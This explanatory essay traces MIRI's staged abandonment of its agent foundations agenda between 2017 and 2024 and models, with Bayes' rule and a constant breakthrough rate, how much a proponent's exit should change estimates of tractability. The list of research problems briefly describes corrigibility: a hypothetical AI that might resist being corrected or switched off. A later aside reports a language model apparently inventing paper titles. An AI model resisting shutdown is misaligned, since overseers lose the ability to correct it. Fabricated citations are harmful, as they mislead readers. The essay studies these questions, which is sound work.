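# What happens to an AI alignment research agenda when its proponents abandon or revise it

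## What a research agenda is and how it can lose standing

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems, including future ones that may exceed human ability in most subjects, pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers organise much of this work into research agendas, each of which sets out a group of problems, a reason why solving them would help, and a proposed way of working on them. Some agendas occupy hundreds of people across several companies. Others have depended on one nonprofit or one author, and some of these lost readers, funding and new contributors when that group or author moved on to other work.

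A research agenda can lose standing for a good reason, since the people who left may have found that it does not work. It can also lose standing merely because outsiders saw somebody leave, even if nothing in the mathematics or the experiments has changed. The main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to reason, decide and pursue goals, which aims to make advanced AI understandable enough to align. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started that agenda and gave it up in stages between 2017 and 2024.

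### Agendas, proponents and standing

Research agendas don't have clear boundaries. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, sorts about 800 links into some 70 agendas. On the survey's *Methodology* page, the editors say they group work into an agenda based on similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". They add that their 2025 list is less "charisma-based" than the previous one. Agendas defined mainly by their leaders can lose the most standing when those leaders leave.

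A proponent is the person or group whose advocacy outsiders associate with an agenda. Publishing an agenda looks like a commitment, and Alex Altair hesitated for that reason. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he worried that readers would think he meant to do these specific things for a long time, expected results, and perhaps belonged to a larger organisation. He was working alone, at roughly the stage of a new PhD student, and expected his plans to change continuously. If readers do take publication as a sign that the proponent expects results, they will probably take withdrawal as a sign that the proponent no longer does.

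Standing is how far others treat an agenda as worth reading, funding, teaching and extending. Nobody can observe it directly, but it shows in new papers and posts, explanatory writing, citations, grants, jobs and newcomers. Arb Research records several of these signs for many agendas, including names, funders, an estimate of full-time staff, the year's output and published critiques. Its 2025 entry for agent foundations has eight names and ten outputs, but no funder or staff estimate. It estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", the everyday work of adjusting models through training. It puts agendas with no public output that year at the bottom of the list and inactive ones in a section called the "Graveyard".

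These entries are rough. The editors spent about two hours on each, do not claim to be specialists, and warn that leaving out a researcher is not strong evidence against that researcher's relevance. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* also reported that three outputs credited to his group had titles that a language model had apparently made up. An empty funder field may therefore mean only that nobody filled it in. Output can also continue for a while after newcomers have stopped arriving, because a paper that appears this year may report work from two years ago.

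### MIRI and agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI, its first goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute began working on that instead. In 2013 it took its current name and made foundational mathematics its main work.

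*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the programme. It argues that tests cannot justify confidence in a system that may act in situations its designers never imagined, and that designers would also need a formal account of what problem the system is meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. Soares and Fallenstein's model was computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No machine can do this, but the description gives programmers the concepts they need to judge whether a practical shortcut works well. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent description for general reasoning.

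A later restatement has a simple picture of what was missing. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the real world. She is smaller than the world she tries to predict, consists of the same material, and can alter her own mind. Existing theory describes Alexei fairly well. The original agenda asked about Emmy, in six problems:

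- The agent as part of its environment. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers. What should replace it for an agent that does live inside its environment?
- Logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. A real reasoner can have the complete blueprint of a machine and still not know which of two chutes a ball will leave by, because working it out takes too long. What probabilities should it use in the meantime?
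- Decision theory. To choose well, an agent compares what would happen under each action, yet a deterministic agent will only ever take one of them. It is unclear what "would happen" means for the rest, especially when the agent faces an exact copy of itself that is bound to make the same choice.
- Trust in one's successors, which MIRI calls Vingean reflection after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a smarter agent cannot check all of its successor's actions in advance. It would like to reason that the successor thinks as it does and that its own thinking is sound, but theorems of Gödel and Löb block this step in formal logic.
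- Corrigibility. How can a designer build an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off, and that has no incentive either to prevent them from pressing the button or to make them press it?
- Value learning. How can a system learn what its operators want from examples that never cover everything they care about?

Demski and Garrabrant work through one strange difficulty, the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its world. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10.

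Now let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". Suppose a proof of *P* exists. Given enough time the agent finds it and takes the 5. That makes *P* true: the agent takes the 5 and gets 5, and the half about the 10 holds because in classical logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true, and the agent's own logic can establish as much. Löb's theorem covers exactly this situation. Writing □*X* for "*X* is provable", it states

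□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.

If one can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then one can prove *P*. The agent therefore finds its proof and takes the 5. Thinking for longer does not help, because a long enough search produces the mistake.

The phrase "agent foundations" has caused confusion. MIRI attached it to the 2014 agenda only in July 2016, in a note added to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), to distinguish the agenda from a second one it was about to pursue in parallel. In a later forum reply, a MIRI staff member said the phrase could mean either work on the original agenda or work on the questions of *Embedded Agency*, which are mostly the same plus "subsystem alignment", the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. Both meanings are tied to a particular list of problems, whereas the person the staff member was answering had used the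 phrase more broadly, for any research that seeks a foundational understanding of agency.

Who counts as working on agent foundations depends on whether the term is used broadly or narrowly. Altair looks for a mathematical definition of an agent and for ways to measure optimisation inside a system, and he leaves decision theory aside because MIRI had already covered it comparatively well. This is agent foundations in the broad sense, but it covers only part of the field in the narrow sense. Work like his can continue even if MIRI closes its own list of problems.

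### Four questions to keep apart

An agenda's technical merit, as opposed to its standing, depends on whether its results are correct, whether they bear on real AI systems, and whether its open problems can be solved. Löb's theorem and the argument about the $5 bill are both correct, for example, but it is a separate question whether either matters for a neural network that never searches for proofs about its own program.

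A fourth question, often confused with these, is whether anyone can solve the problems in the time available. The answer depends on a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive, and that forecast can change while the agenda stays the same. A programme that needs thirty years looks reasonable to someone who expects dangerous AI in forty, but hopeless if they revise their forecast to ten. Tractability, the progress that a given amount of work should yield, belongs with the question of whether the problems can be solved, and becomes a question about time only when someone adds a deadline.

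Soares and Fallenstein were fairly careful in calling their research problems "tractable". They meant that the problems were concrete and allowed immediate progress, and they conceded that it was "less clear whether they can be fully solved". They accepted a risk that the work would prove irrelevant. They set no deadline, since they expected the understanding to help whether smarter-than-human AI took ten years or a hundred. MIRI reports that by 2020 its leaders doubted that its existing directions would bear fruit "in time".

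In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, reviewed five of MIRI's recent results with help from four technical advisers and eight outside academics, assessing relevance and progress separately. Reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one clear exception, and the staff compared the total progress to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving these problems would be crucial for reducing risk. There was strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning.

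Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to fund four to six more researchers. It called its judgment of the research's relevance particularly tentative, and noted that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' lukewarm response was weak evidence about its progress.

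### Four events that one headline can cover

People use "abandoning" an agenda to describe quite different events. Strictly, a proponent abandons an agenda when it stops working on or supporting it, whether or not it calls the agenda wrong. MIRI's second agenda, on alignment for machine-learning systems, is a clear example. According to *Agent foundations*, a page on the personal wiki Issawiki, MIRI cancelled it when two researchers left. By that account, the agenda ended for lack of people, not because anyone had refuted it.

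A proponent revises an agenda by keeping part of it and publicly changing its claims, scope or methods. *Embedded Agency* did this when it regrouped MIRI's existing problems around the situation of an agent that is part of its environment, and added subsystem alignment. MIRI kept working on the existing problems.

Declaring an agenda wrong is a claim about its merit and should be supported by something others can check, such as a counterexample or a failed experiment. Someone who makes that claim can keep working in the area. Max Harms proposed that corrigibility should be an AI's single target (CAST). Arb Research lists his post *Serious Flaws in CAST* among the year's outputs and also lists him among the people active in that area.

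An employer can also close the team working on an agenda for reasons of budget or internal politics unrelated to the research. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, and Arb Research found no named successor. One of that team's ideas, weak-to-strong generalisation, uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. It still has its own active entry in the 2025 survey, with four outputs and an estimated 2 to 20 full-time staff.

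### Why explanatory writing is exposed

Explanation is probably the easiest sign of standing to lose. The alignment community calls it distillation, which the LessWrong page *Distillation and pedagogy* defines as making a complex subject easier to understand, so that newcomers can learn existing ideas and go on to find more. Olah and Carter (2017) argue in *Research Debt* that distillation is hard because a good explanation often has to transform the idea, which can take as much effort as the original discovery. They also argue that it is poorly rewarded, since it has no career path, colleagues don't see it as a real research contribution, and most good researchers decide it isn't worth taking energy away from getting results. They base this on experience rather than data, but it is easy to believe of a field where much of the writing is unpaid.

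On their account, audience size matters because the effort of writing an explanation stays the same however many people read it, while the total time saved grows with each reader. Suppose an explanation takes 100 hours to write and saves each reader two hours. With 80 readers, it saves 160 hours and is worth writing. If a well-known group's departure halves the expected audience, it saves only 80 hours and is no longer worth writing, even though its theorems are still true. Losing readers is therefore a stronger reason not to write an introduction than to abandon a proof, because introductions are written mainly for readers, while researchers have other reasons to finish a proof.

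Altair wanted a better explanation of what agent foundations is and why people think it valuable. He considered explaining complex ideas one of his strengths. He thought he was unlikely to write the explanation himself, but would consider it if more people told him it would be useful.

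## What MIRI gave up between 2017 and 2024, and the reasons it gave

MIRI withdrew from agent foundations through a series of decisions over seven years, and its reasons changed during that time. In August 2016, MIRI (2016) still planned to split its research time between agent foundations and the machine-learning agenda, led by Jessica Taylor, that it later cancelled. It ranked technical progress as its first priority, ahead of hiring and closer ties with other researchers.

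### 2017: shorter forecasts and a new programme

MIRI's senior staff changed their forecasts before they changed their research. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that they now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, sooner than before. They pointed to the money and talent entering the field, to companies that openly named AGI as their goal, and to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. They were struck by how few new ideas AlphaGo had needed. The change was moderate. MIRI's researchers disagreed about dates, and as a group they still put medium-to-high probability on AGI not arriving by 2035.

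Forecasts of earlier AGI affected research priorities in two ways. Slow lines of work became less likely to pay off before AGI arrived. An early AGI was also more likely to resemble existing machine-learning systems, which made research on those systems more relevant.

Later that year MIRI (2017) told donors that it was exploring new directions "while also continuing to push on our agent foundations agenda". But Nate Soares, who set MIRI's strategy, expected less from that agenda. He scored public progress in each area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). MIRI grouped logical uncertainty with the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent. Soares gave this area 5 for both 2015 and 2016, and forecast 2 for 2017. He gave trust in one's successors 4 for 2016, and forecast 1 for 2017. His forecast for decision theory stayed at 3.

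These numbers depended partly on how many hours MIRI intended to spend on each area, and it intended to spend many of its hours elsewhere, so they don't necessarily show that MIRI thought the problems had become harder. Its earlier forecasts had also not been very accurate. Of the ten for 2015 and 2016, five matched the score that MIRI later gave itself and four missed by two points or more.

The new programme stayed mostly private until November 2018, when *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described its general themes. MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent with a method that was just as widely applicable but that people could understand and direct from the start. Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI also wanted to build parts of a thinking system whose reasoning people could follow, and to run experiments on deeper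 alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software. Much of this work was programming in Haskell, a language that suits people who think in terms of formal logic.

Soares's main argument for the programme was that it could grow, because excellent engineers could now turn their hours into progress, whereas agent foundations had needed "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) likewise calls the new lines "much easier to hire for". This tractability mattered more to MIRI because its staff thought they had to hurry.

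MIRI's new research looked for an alternative to existing machine learning, even though the forecasts were that an early AGI would probably resemble it. Soares argued that a system built on principles like those used in 2018 would be too opaque to align, even after major progress in making such systems more robust. On that view, the programme could help only if somebody built AGI on different foundations, which is hard to do when time is short.

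Soares said the new work attacked the same sort of problem as the old work, but from new angles. He said that anyone who was not excited by logical induction, MIRI's method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, would probably not be excited by the new work either. He reported that while working on the new lines he had come across a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns agents that can trust successors who reason as they do. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". He also wrote that the problems of embedded agency "continue to be a major focus".

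### 2018: research without publication

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI had stopped publishing most of its results. Under its new "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, MIRI kept results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

His view of the research's purpose helps explain the policy. He called the aim "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and about what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. By twenty, he had resolved this confusion by learning concepts that mathematicians had worked out since 1700. Logical induction mattered to him in the same way, because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical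 facts. He did not expect machine-learning researchers to use it, and he thought most people outside MIRI would see the new work as academic.

Soares argued for privacy partly because half-finished ideas were of little use to others, and explaining them took time away from having better ones. Researchers at closed retreats reported thinking more freely when they knew nothing they said would be shared outside the group. Soares also worried that an insight meant to make AI safer might help someone make it more powerful.

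Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance what a given alignment insight would lead to. Some insights might resemble interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound so that the user knows how large the error can be. Discovering it does nothing to speed up anyone's computations, and alignment ideas like it should be shared with everybody. Other insights might resemble probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering the methods that can. Alignment ideas of this kind might bring dangerous AI closer.

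He accepted that the danger would be smaller if existing deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence anyone's progress. But staff disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon. MIRI therefore justified its change of research partly by the chance that AGI was near, and its secrecy partly by the chance that it was not. These reasons are consistent because MIRI was not confidently forecasting either outcome.

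Soares expected the policy to make recruiting harder for MIRI, reduce feedback from other scientists, and leave MIRI with less to show donors. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment but expected MIRI to bear most of the other drawbacks in full.

None of these reasons bears on whether agent foundations was correct or solvable. The policy did make those questions harder for outsiders to answer, because they had mostly never seen the work that MIRI later said had failed. Under the policy, Soares also encouraged researchers to treat exposition and distillation as secondary, more than five years before the Agent Foundations team left.

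### 2020: "largely failed", for reasons unknown

By December 2019, staff thought the 2017 directions were making steady progress, but they were disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in a strategy update (MIRI, 2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

The project he meant was the search for foundations that did not depend on gradient descent. It wasn't the agenda of 2014, although the two shared people and ideas, and MIRI went on with agent foundations in parallel. In fact, the two pieces of public work that MIRI found most interesting that year both belonged to it:

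- Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. Standard models begin with an agent, an environment and a fixed channel between them, like Alexei with his screen and controller. Garrabrant's framework treats that boundary as something that depends on how one divides up a physical situation.
- Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. It models a reasoner whose list of hypotheses may not include the true one, which is Emmy's position.

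Soares was unsure why the 2017 project had failed. He named three possibilities: MIRI had carried it out badly, the domain was inherently difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. The answer matters to anyone considering similar work. If MIRI executed the project poorly, another group might do better. If the domain is hard, every group should expect slow progress. A flawed theory would be a reason to stop, since the ideas would be incorrect or would not apply to the systems they were meant for. Soares probably did not see a flawed theory as the main explanation, since he and many of his colleagues kept some hope in the theory, and some staff stayed on to try to rescue the projects.

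He gave another reason that holds whichever explanation is right. He wrote that alignment researchers work "under a deadline", so people whose work is going slowly enough should give up and turn to something with a real chance. Because this argument is only about time, it could justify leaving an agenda that was correct, relevant and solvable if something faster was available.

MIRI gave up its plan without a faster one to replace it, and had to search for a new one. Its research leaders remained as pessimistic as before about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from others, and they expected that their next work would not resemble what was popular elsewhere. MIRI explicitly denied that dropping its plan was a reason to prefer another group's approach.

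Lack of money does not explain the decision either. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $4.38 million that year. MIRI held no winter fundraiser, partly because of this support and partly because it had no settled plans to present to donors.

### January 2024: policy and communications before research

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans while supporting agent foundations and the 2017 directions on a smaller scale. According to one staff member, MIRI thought that any idea with even a little hope deserved funding, whether at MIRI or elsewhere, but that only an idea with significant hope should become the focus of the whole organisation. No idea met that second standard at the time. Researchers could follow their own directions, and Garrabrant and Abram Demski continued to work on problems related to embedded agency.

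MIRI's focus shifted in 2023, and its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out the new strategy in a public post in January 2024. The institute would press for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, explain its view of the danger to a broad audience, and continue to fund a portfolio of research. Policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Bourgon did not announce the end of any research programme, and he spoke of expanding the research team.

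He gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and its leaders doubted that alignment research would succeed unless governments first gave the field more time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of them expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away and the mean was 14.6 years, with one person forecasting 52.

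The other reason was that persuasion had gone better than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, had found a receptive audience. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader opened by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than anything else it knew of. It could reasonably move staff for that reason even if it had learnt nothing new about the mathematics they had been working on.

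In a footnote, the post also gives the harsher judgment, held by both Soares and Yudkowsky, that humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would rather have people work on enhancing human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. If that is right, a few more decades would not be enough unless the researchers themselves changed. This claim about solvability applies to every alignment agenda that present-day humans might pursue. Bourgon reported that staff differed in how much hope they had in the alternative.

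One member of staff dissented in the post. The dissenter agreed that MIRI could contribute to policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater advantage over the medium to long term and wanted to hire more empirical researchers. This person preferred technical work that would help regulators, such as safety standards, and suggested using MIRI's experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for that work. They also expected more from persuading the people who run AI laboratories than from regulation in the next one to three years. The dissenter was defending research at MIRI more than the 2014 problem list, which would have become a source of ideas for standards and regulation.

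MIRI changed its leadership along with its strategy, and announced Bourgon's new role in October 2023. Stewart (2024) reports in *April 2024 Newsletter* that Soares moved from chief executive to president, and that MIRI hired Lisa Thiergart to manage research and Gretta Duleba to manage communications. As of April 2024, the communications team expected to grow significantly over the next year.

### June 2024: the Agent Foundations team leaves

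MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter*, dated 14 June, begins with the case for shutting down frontier AI development. In the same issue, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers.

MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team. As AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes", and had turned to other priorities. The stated reason was again a lack of time, and MIRI praised the team's work warmly without calling any of it mistaken.

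Leadership had considered keeping the team by changing its focus or by making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with money restricted to that group. In fiscal sponsorship, an established nonprofit handles the money and legal status of a separate project. Leadership decided that parting ways made the most sense but did not publicly explain what was wrong with the alternatives.

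In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski, posting as abramdemski (2024), described the team as "eliminated" and wrote that dealing with the process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. A reader who was helping the team's members find another sponsor at first thought the decision so bad that he drafted an open letter against it. After talking to them, he concluded that they would be better off in their own organisation, free to set their agendas and raise their own money, than in one that had no hope for their work.

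Another reader argued that the point of a pause in AI development is to use the extra time. This reader asked why MIRI, if it wanted a pause, would not at least act as fiscal sponsor for research that would need doing during one.

A MIRI staff member replied that leadership did not have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations in particular to want to keep supporting it, though the staff member personally considered its existence "net-positive". The staff member added that MIRI still paid for some alignment research and expected to support more, and that it was open to alignment projects whose value depended on a pause, if they were promising and suited MIRI.

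This reply suggests that the deadline was not the full explanation. If agent foundations had lacked only time, it should have been a strong candidate for work that a pause would make worthwhile. Leadership must have had some further doubt, either about the agenda or about whether MIRI was the right place for it. The staff member did not say which, and named no problem, method or result that had disappointed them. "Net-positive" is also a low standard, since a programme can be worth having in the world and still be a poor use of one organisation's money and attention.

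In December, MIRI (2024) concluded more broadly that alignment research at MIRI and in the wider field had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Because this judgment applies to all alignment research, it is no reason to rank agent foundations below other work in the field.

### What staff have said since

During MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025, a donor asked which past projects had been clear successes. An employee, giving a personal opinion and not MIRI's position, named the Agent Foundations team as one. The employee thought the team had been an excellent bet at the time and had produced a lot of good research, and that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee also thought a large, speculative research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet even though essentially nothing came of it.

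This is the view of one person, who had an interest in presenting MIRI's record well to donors and could not speak for Soares or Yudkowsky. It is compatible with the decision to let the team go, because research can be a good bet at the start and produce valuable ideas, yet still look too slow to continue ten years later.

MIRI said in the same fundraiser that it still supported a small amount of in-house technical alignment research. In 2026 a former head of its communications team, who had left on good terms early that year, said that MIRI had never stopped doing this research, though it had become a much smaller part of MIRI's work. The former head reasoned that since MIRI did not want to halt AI forever, the world would eventually need a technical solution. This person was by then doing technical alignment research full time, but declined to say how many people still did it at MIRI.

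None of MIRI's main strategy statements from 2017 to 2024 identifies an incorrect result in agent foundations.

| Date | What MIRI dropped | Stated reason | Question the reason answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Agent foundations as the main focus; the work continued | AGI likely to come sooner and to resemble existing systems; new directions easier to staff | Solvable in time; also relevant and solvable |
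| November 2018 | Publication by default | Faster and freer research; risk of helping to build more powerful AI | None of the four |
| December 2020 | The 2017 directions as the main effort | Too slow for the deadline; execution, difficulty or theory at fault | Solvable in time; the rest left open |
| January 2024 | Research as the top priority | Alignment field too slow; public and policymakers more receptive | Solvable in time; solvable at all, in a footnote |
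| June 2024 | The Agent Foundations team | Significant results unlikely in time; too little hope in this agenda in particular | Solvable in time; the further doubt unexplained |

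## How much a proponent's exit should change an estimate of tractability

Most people who heard in June 2024 that the Agent Foundations team was leaving MIRI had not checked the team's proofs and never would. How far the news should lower their earlier opinion of the agenda, which may have been vague, depends on how likely MIRI was to let the team go if the agenda was tractable and how likely it was to do so if the agenda was not.

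Tractability is a matter of degree, but treating it as yes-or-no makes the arithmetic easier. Here, an agenda counts as tractable if a few hundred more researcher-years would probably solve its main problems. This definition leaves out any deadline, which needs separate treatment.

### Bayes' rule and the reasons for leaving

As Downey explains in *Absence of Evidence*, an observation is evidence against a hypothesis if it is less likely when the hypothesis is true than when the alternative is. The likelihood ratio measures how much less likely. For an exit, it is the probability that the proponent leaves a tractable agenda divided by the probability that the proponent leaves an intractable one. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio:

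odds after the exit = odds before the exit × P(exit | tractable) / P(exit | not tractable)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25.

Nobody has measured how often researchers leave good agendas, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.20 that an agenda is tractable, and thinks its proponent would leave with probability 0.3 if it is tractable and 0.8 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. When the proponent leaves, the odds that the agenda is tractable fall from 0.25 to about 0.094, so the probability falls from 0.20 to about 0.09.

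Now suppose the proponent also has an outside reason to leave, such as an attractive opening in policy work. The probability of leaving a tractable agenda rises to 0.7, while the probability of leaving an intractable one stays at 0.8. The ratio is now 0.875, and the estimate falls only from 0.20 to about 0.18. The same departure is now weak evidence because the proponent would probably have left a tractable agenda too.

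Both probabilities also depend on what the reader already knows. MIRI announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably come before research. Readers who had taken this into account should have been less surprised when the team left in June, and should have changed their estimate less. Readers who have worked through the mathematics should also change their estimate less, because it already reflects some of what the proponent knew.

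### What staying implies

If an exit lowers the estimate, staying must raise it. In the first example, the proponent stays with probability 0.7 if the agenda is tractable and 0.2 if it is not. This ratio of 3.5 raises the estimate from 0.20 to about 0.47. With the outside reason, staying raises the estimate to about 0.27.

Yudkowsky, whose loss of hope contributed to MIRI's exit, explained the general rule in an early essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A person's estimate before an observation must equal the average of the estimates they could hold after it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In the first example, the reader starts at 0.20 and gives the proponent a 0.70 chance of leaving. The estimate falls to 0.086 if the proponent leaves and rises to 0.467 if they stay, and the weighted average of the two is 0.20. Because the reader thought an exit was more likely, it moves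 the estimate less than staying would have.

"Conservation of Expected Evidence" opens with Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how courts reasoned about them. Courts treated a bad life as proof of an accused woman's guilt, but they also treated a good life as proof, because witches were thought to take care to appear virtuous. A critic of agent foundations would make the same mistake by dismissing MIRI's persistence as stubbornness and treating its exit as an admission that the work was intractable. If MIRI would have persisted whatever it found, its persistence carries no information, but then the critic has to explain why it eventually left.

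The rule also applies year by year. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a proponent has a 4 percent chance of leaving a tractable agenda in any year and a 15 percent chance of leaving an intractable one. If the proponent stays for ten years, a reader who began with a 0.20 probability that the agenda is tractable should now be at about 0.46. If the proponent then leaves, the estimate drops to about 0.18. This looks like a collapse to someone who has just started following the agenda, but it is close to the reader's original estimate because the ten years of staying and the exit nearly cancel out.

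This calculation considers only whether the proponent stayed, and what the research achieved in those ten years could easily matter more. But it shows a common error. People who did not raise their estimate of agent foundations' tractability during the years MIRI supported it should not lower that estimate by the full amount when MIRI stopped.

### Hope can fall while the problem stays the same

MIRI's stated reason in June 2024 was that significant results looked unlikely in time. A simple model shows how much work the words "in time" can do. Assume that a research programme has the same small chance of a breakthrough every year, at a rate *r*. The chance that the breakthrough comes within *t* years is then

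1 − e^(−*rt*).

With *r* = 0.03, or just under a 3 percent chance of success in any one year, the chance of success is about 45 percent within 20 years and about 14 percent within 5. If someone moves their forecast of dangerous AI from 20 years away to 5, their estimate of the programme's chance of succeeding in time falls by more than two thirds, even though the problem is as hard as before.

At the same 3 percent rate, the median forecast of nine years in MIRI's internal 2023 poll gives a chance of about 24 percent, and the highest forecast, 52 years, gives about 79 percent. Two researchers with those forecasts could agree about every theorem and open problem and still disagree about whether the work was worth pursuing.

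The model probably makes foundational research look too promising, because it assumes a breakthrough is useful immediately. If developers need three more years to build anything with it, the 20-year chance falls to about 40 percent and the 5-year chance to about 6 percent. Agent foundations was meant to supply concepts that others would later turn into designs, so some delay was part of the plan.

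A constant rate has some empirical support. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and recorded when they were proposed and resolved, with an update in 2020. It used a Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method for data in which some cases are still open. The share of conjectures still unresolved fell close to exponentially, as it would under a constant rate, with a half-life of 117 years. That implies a chance of resolution of about 0.6 percent a year, 3 percent within 5 years and 11 percent within 20.

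AI Impacts warned that various biases probably distort these figures. One likely bias is that a conjecture proved within a few months rarely becomes famous enough for a Wikipedia page, so the sample leans toward hard problems. Agent foundations also differs from a list of conjectures because much of its work is finding the right definition, and several definitions might do. Even so, 3 percent a year looks generous if its central problems are at all like famous open problems in mathematics.

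The rate can also change, and since 2024 there has been good reason to think it might. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that OpenAI's model Astra, then unreleased, had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, said such models were changing mathematical research dramatically. In the constant-rate model, only the product of the rate and the time matters, so a fourfold increase in the rate would exactly offset cutting the time from 20 years to 5.

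Agent foundations probably won't get the full benefit of AI's progress in mathematics. Erdős left precise questions whose answers other mathematicians can check, but nobody has stated precisely what a good theory of corrigibility would have to prove. Faster AI progress may also leave less time for the research. Still, leaders who lost hope in 2020 or early 2024 were mostly extrapolating from the pace of human mathematicians, so their forecasts need adjusting in late 2026.

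### How far to trust an insider

A proponent who has spent ten years on an agenda normally knows it far better than any reader. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the work, knew the researchers and had seen what they tried. If people this close to an agenda lose hope, their judgment seems to deserve more weight than an outside reviewer's.

In this case, however, the insiders disagreed. The team members knew the current work at least as well as the leaders who sponsored it, and Garrabrant's group meant to continue as independent researchers. A reader might give the leaders' exit the likelihood ratio of 0.375 from the first example and treat the researchers' persistence as only mild evidence, since people often carry on with what they are good at. If the probability that the researchers persist is 0.9 when the agenda is tractable and 0.6 when it is not, and the two judgments are independent,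 the estimate ends at about 0.12 instead of 0.09. This correction is small, but a report of only the leaders' view would omit it.

A proponent can know an agenda well without knowing how hard its problems are. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano argued that Yudkowsky's confidence about the difficulty of alignment rested largely on his own experience of working on it, and that society as a whole had spent very little effort on the problem. Christiano thought MIRI probably couldn't make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He therefore considered MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable.

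The odds calculation can account for this argument. Suppose a small team would fail nine times out of ten on a problem that a whole field could solve, and would always fail on one that no field could solve. The likelihood ratio for its failure is 0.9, which lowers a tractability estimate of 0.20 to about 0.18. The failure is strong evidence against tractability only if the team had a good chance of solving the problem if it was solvable.

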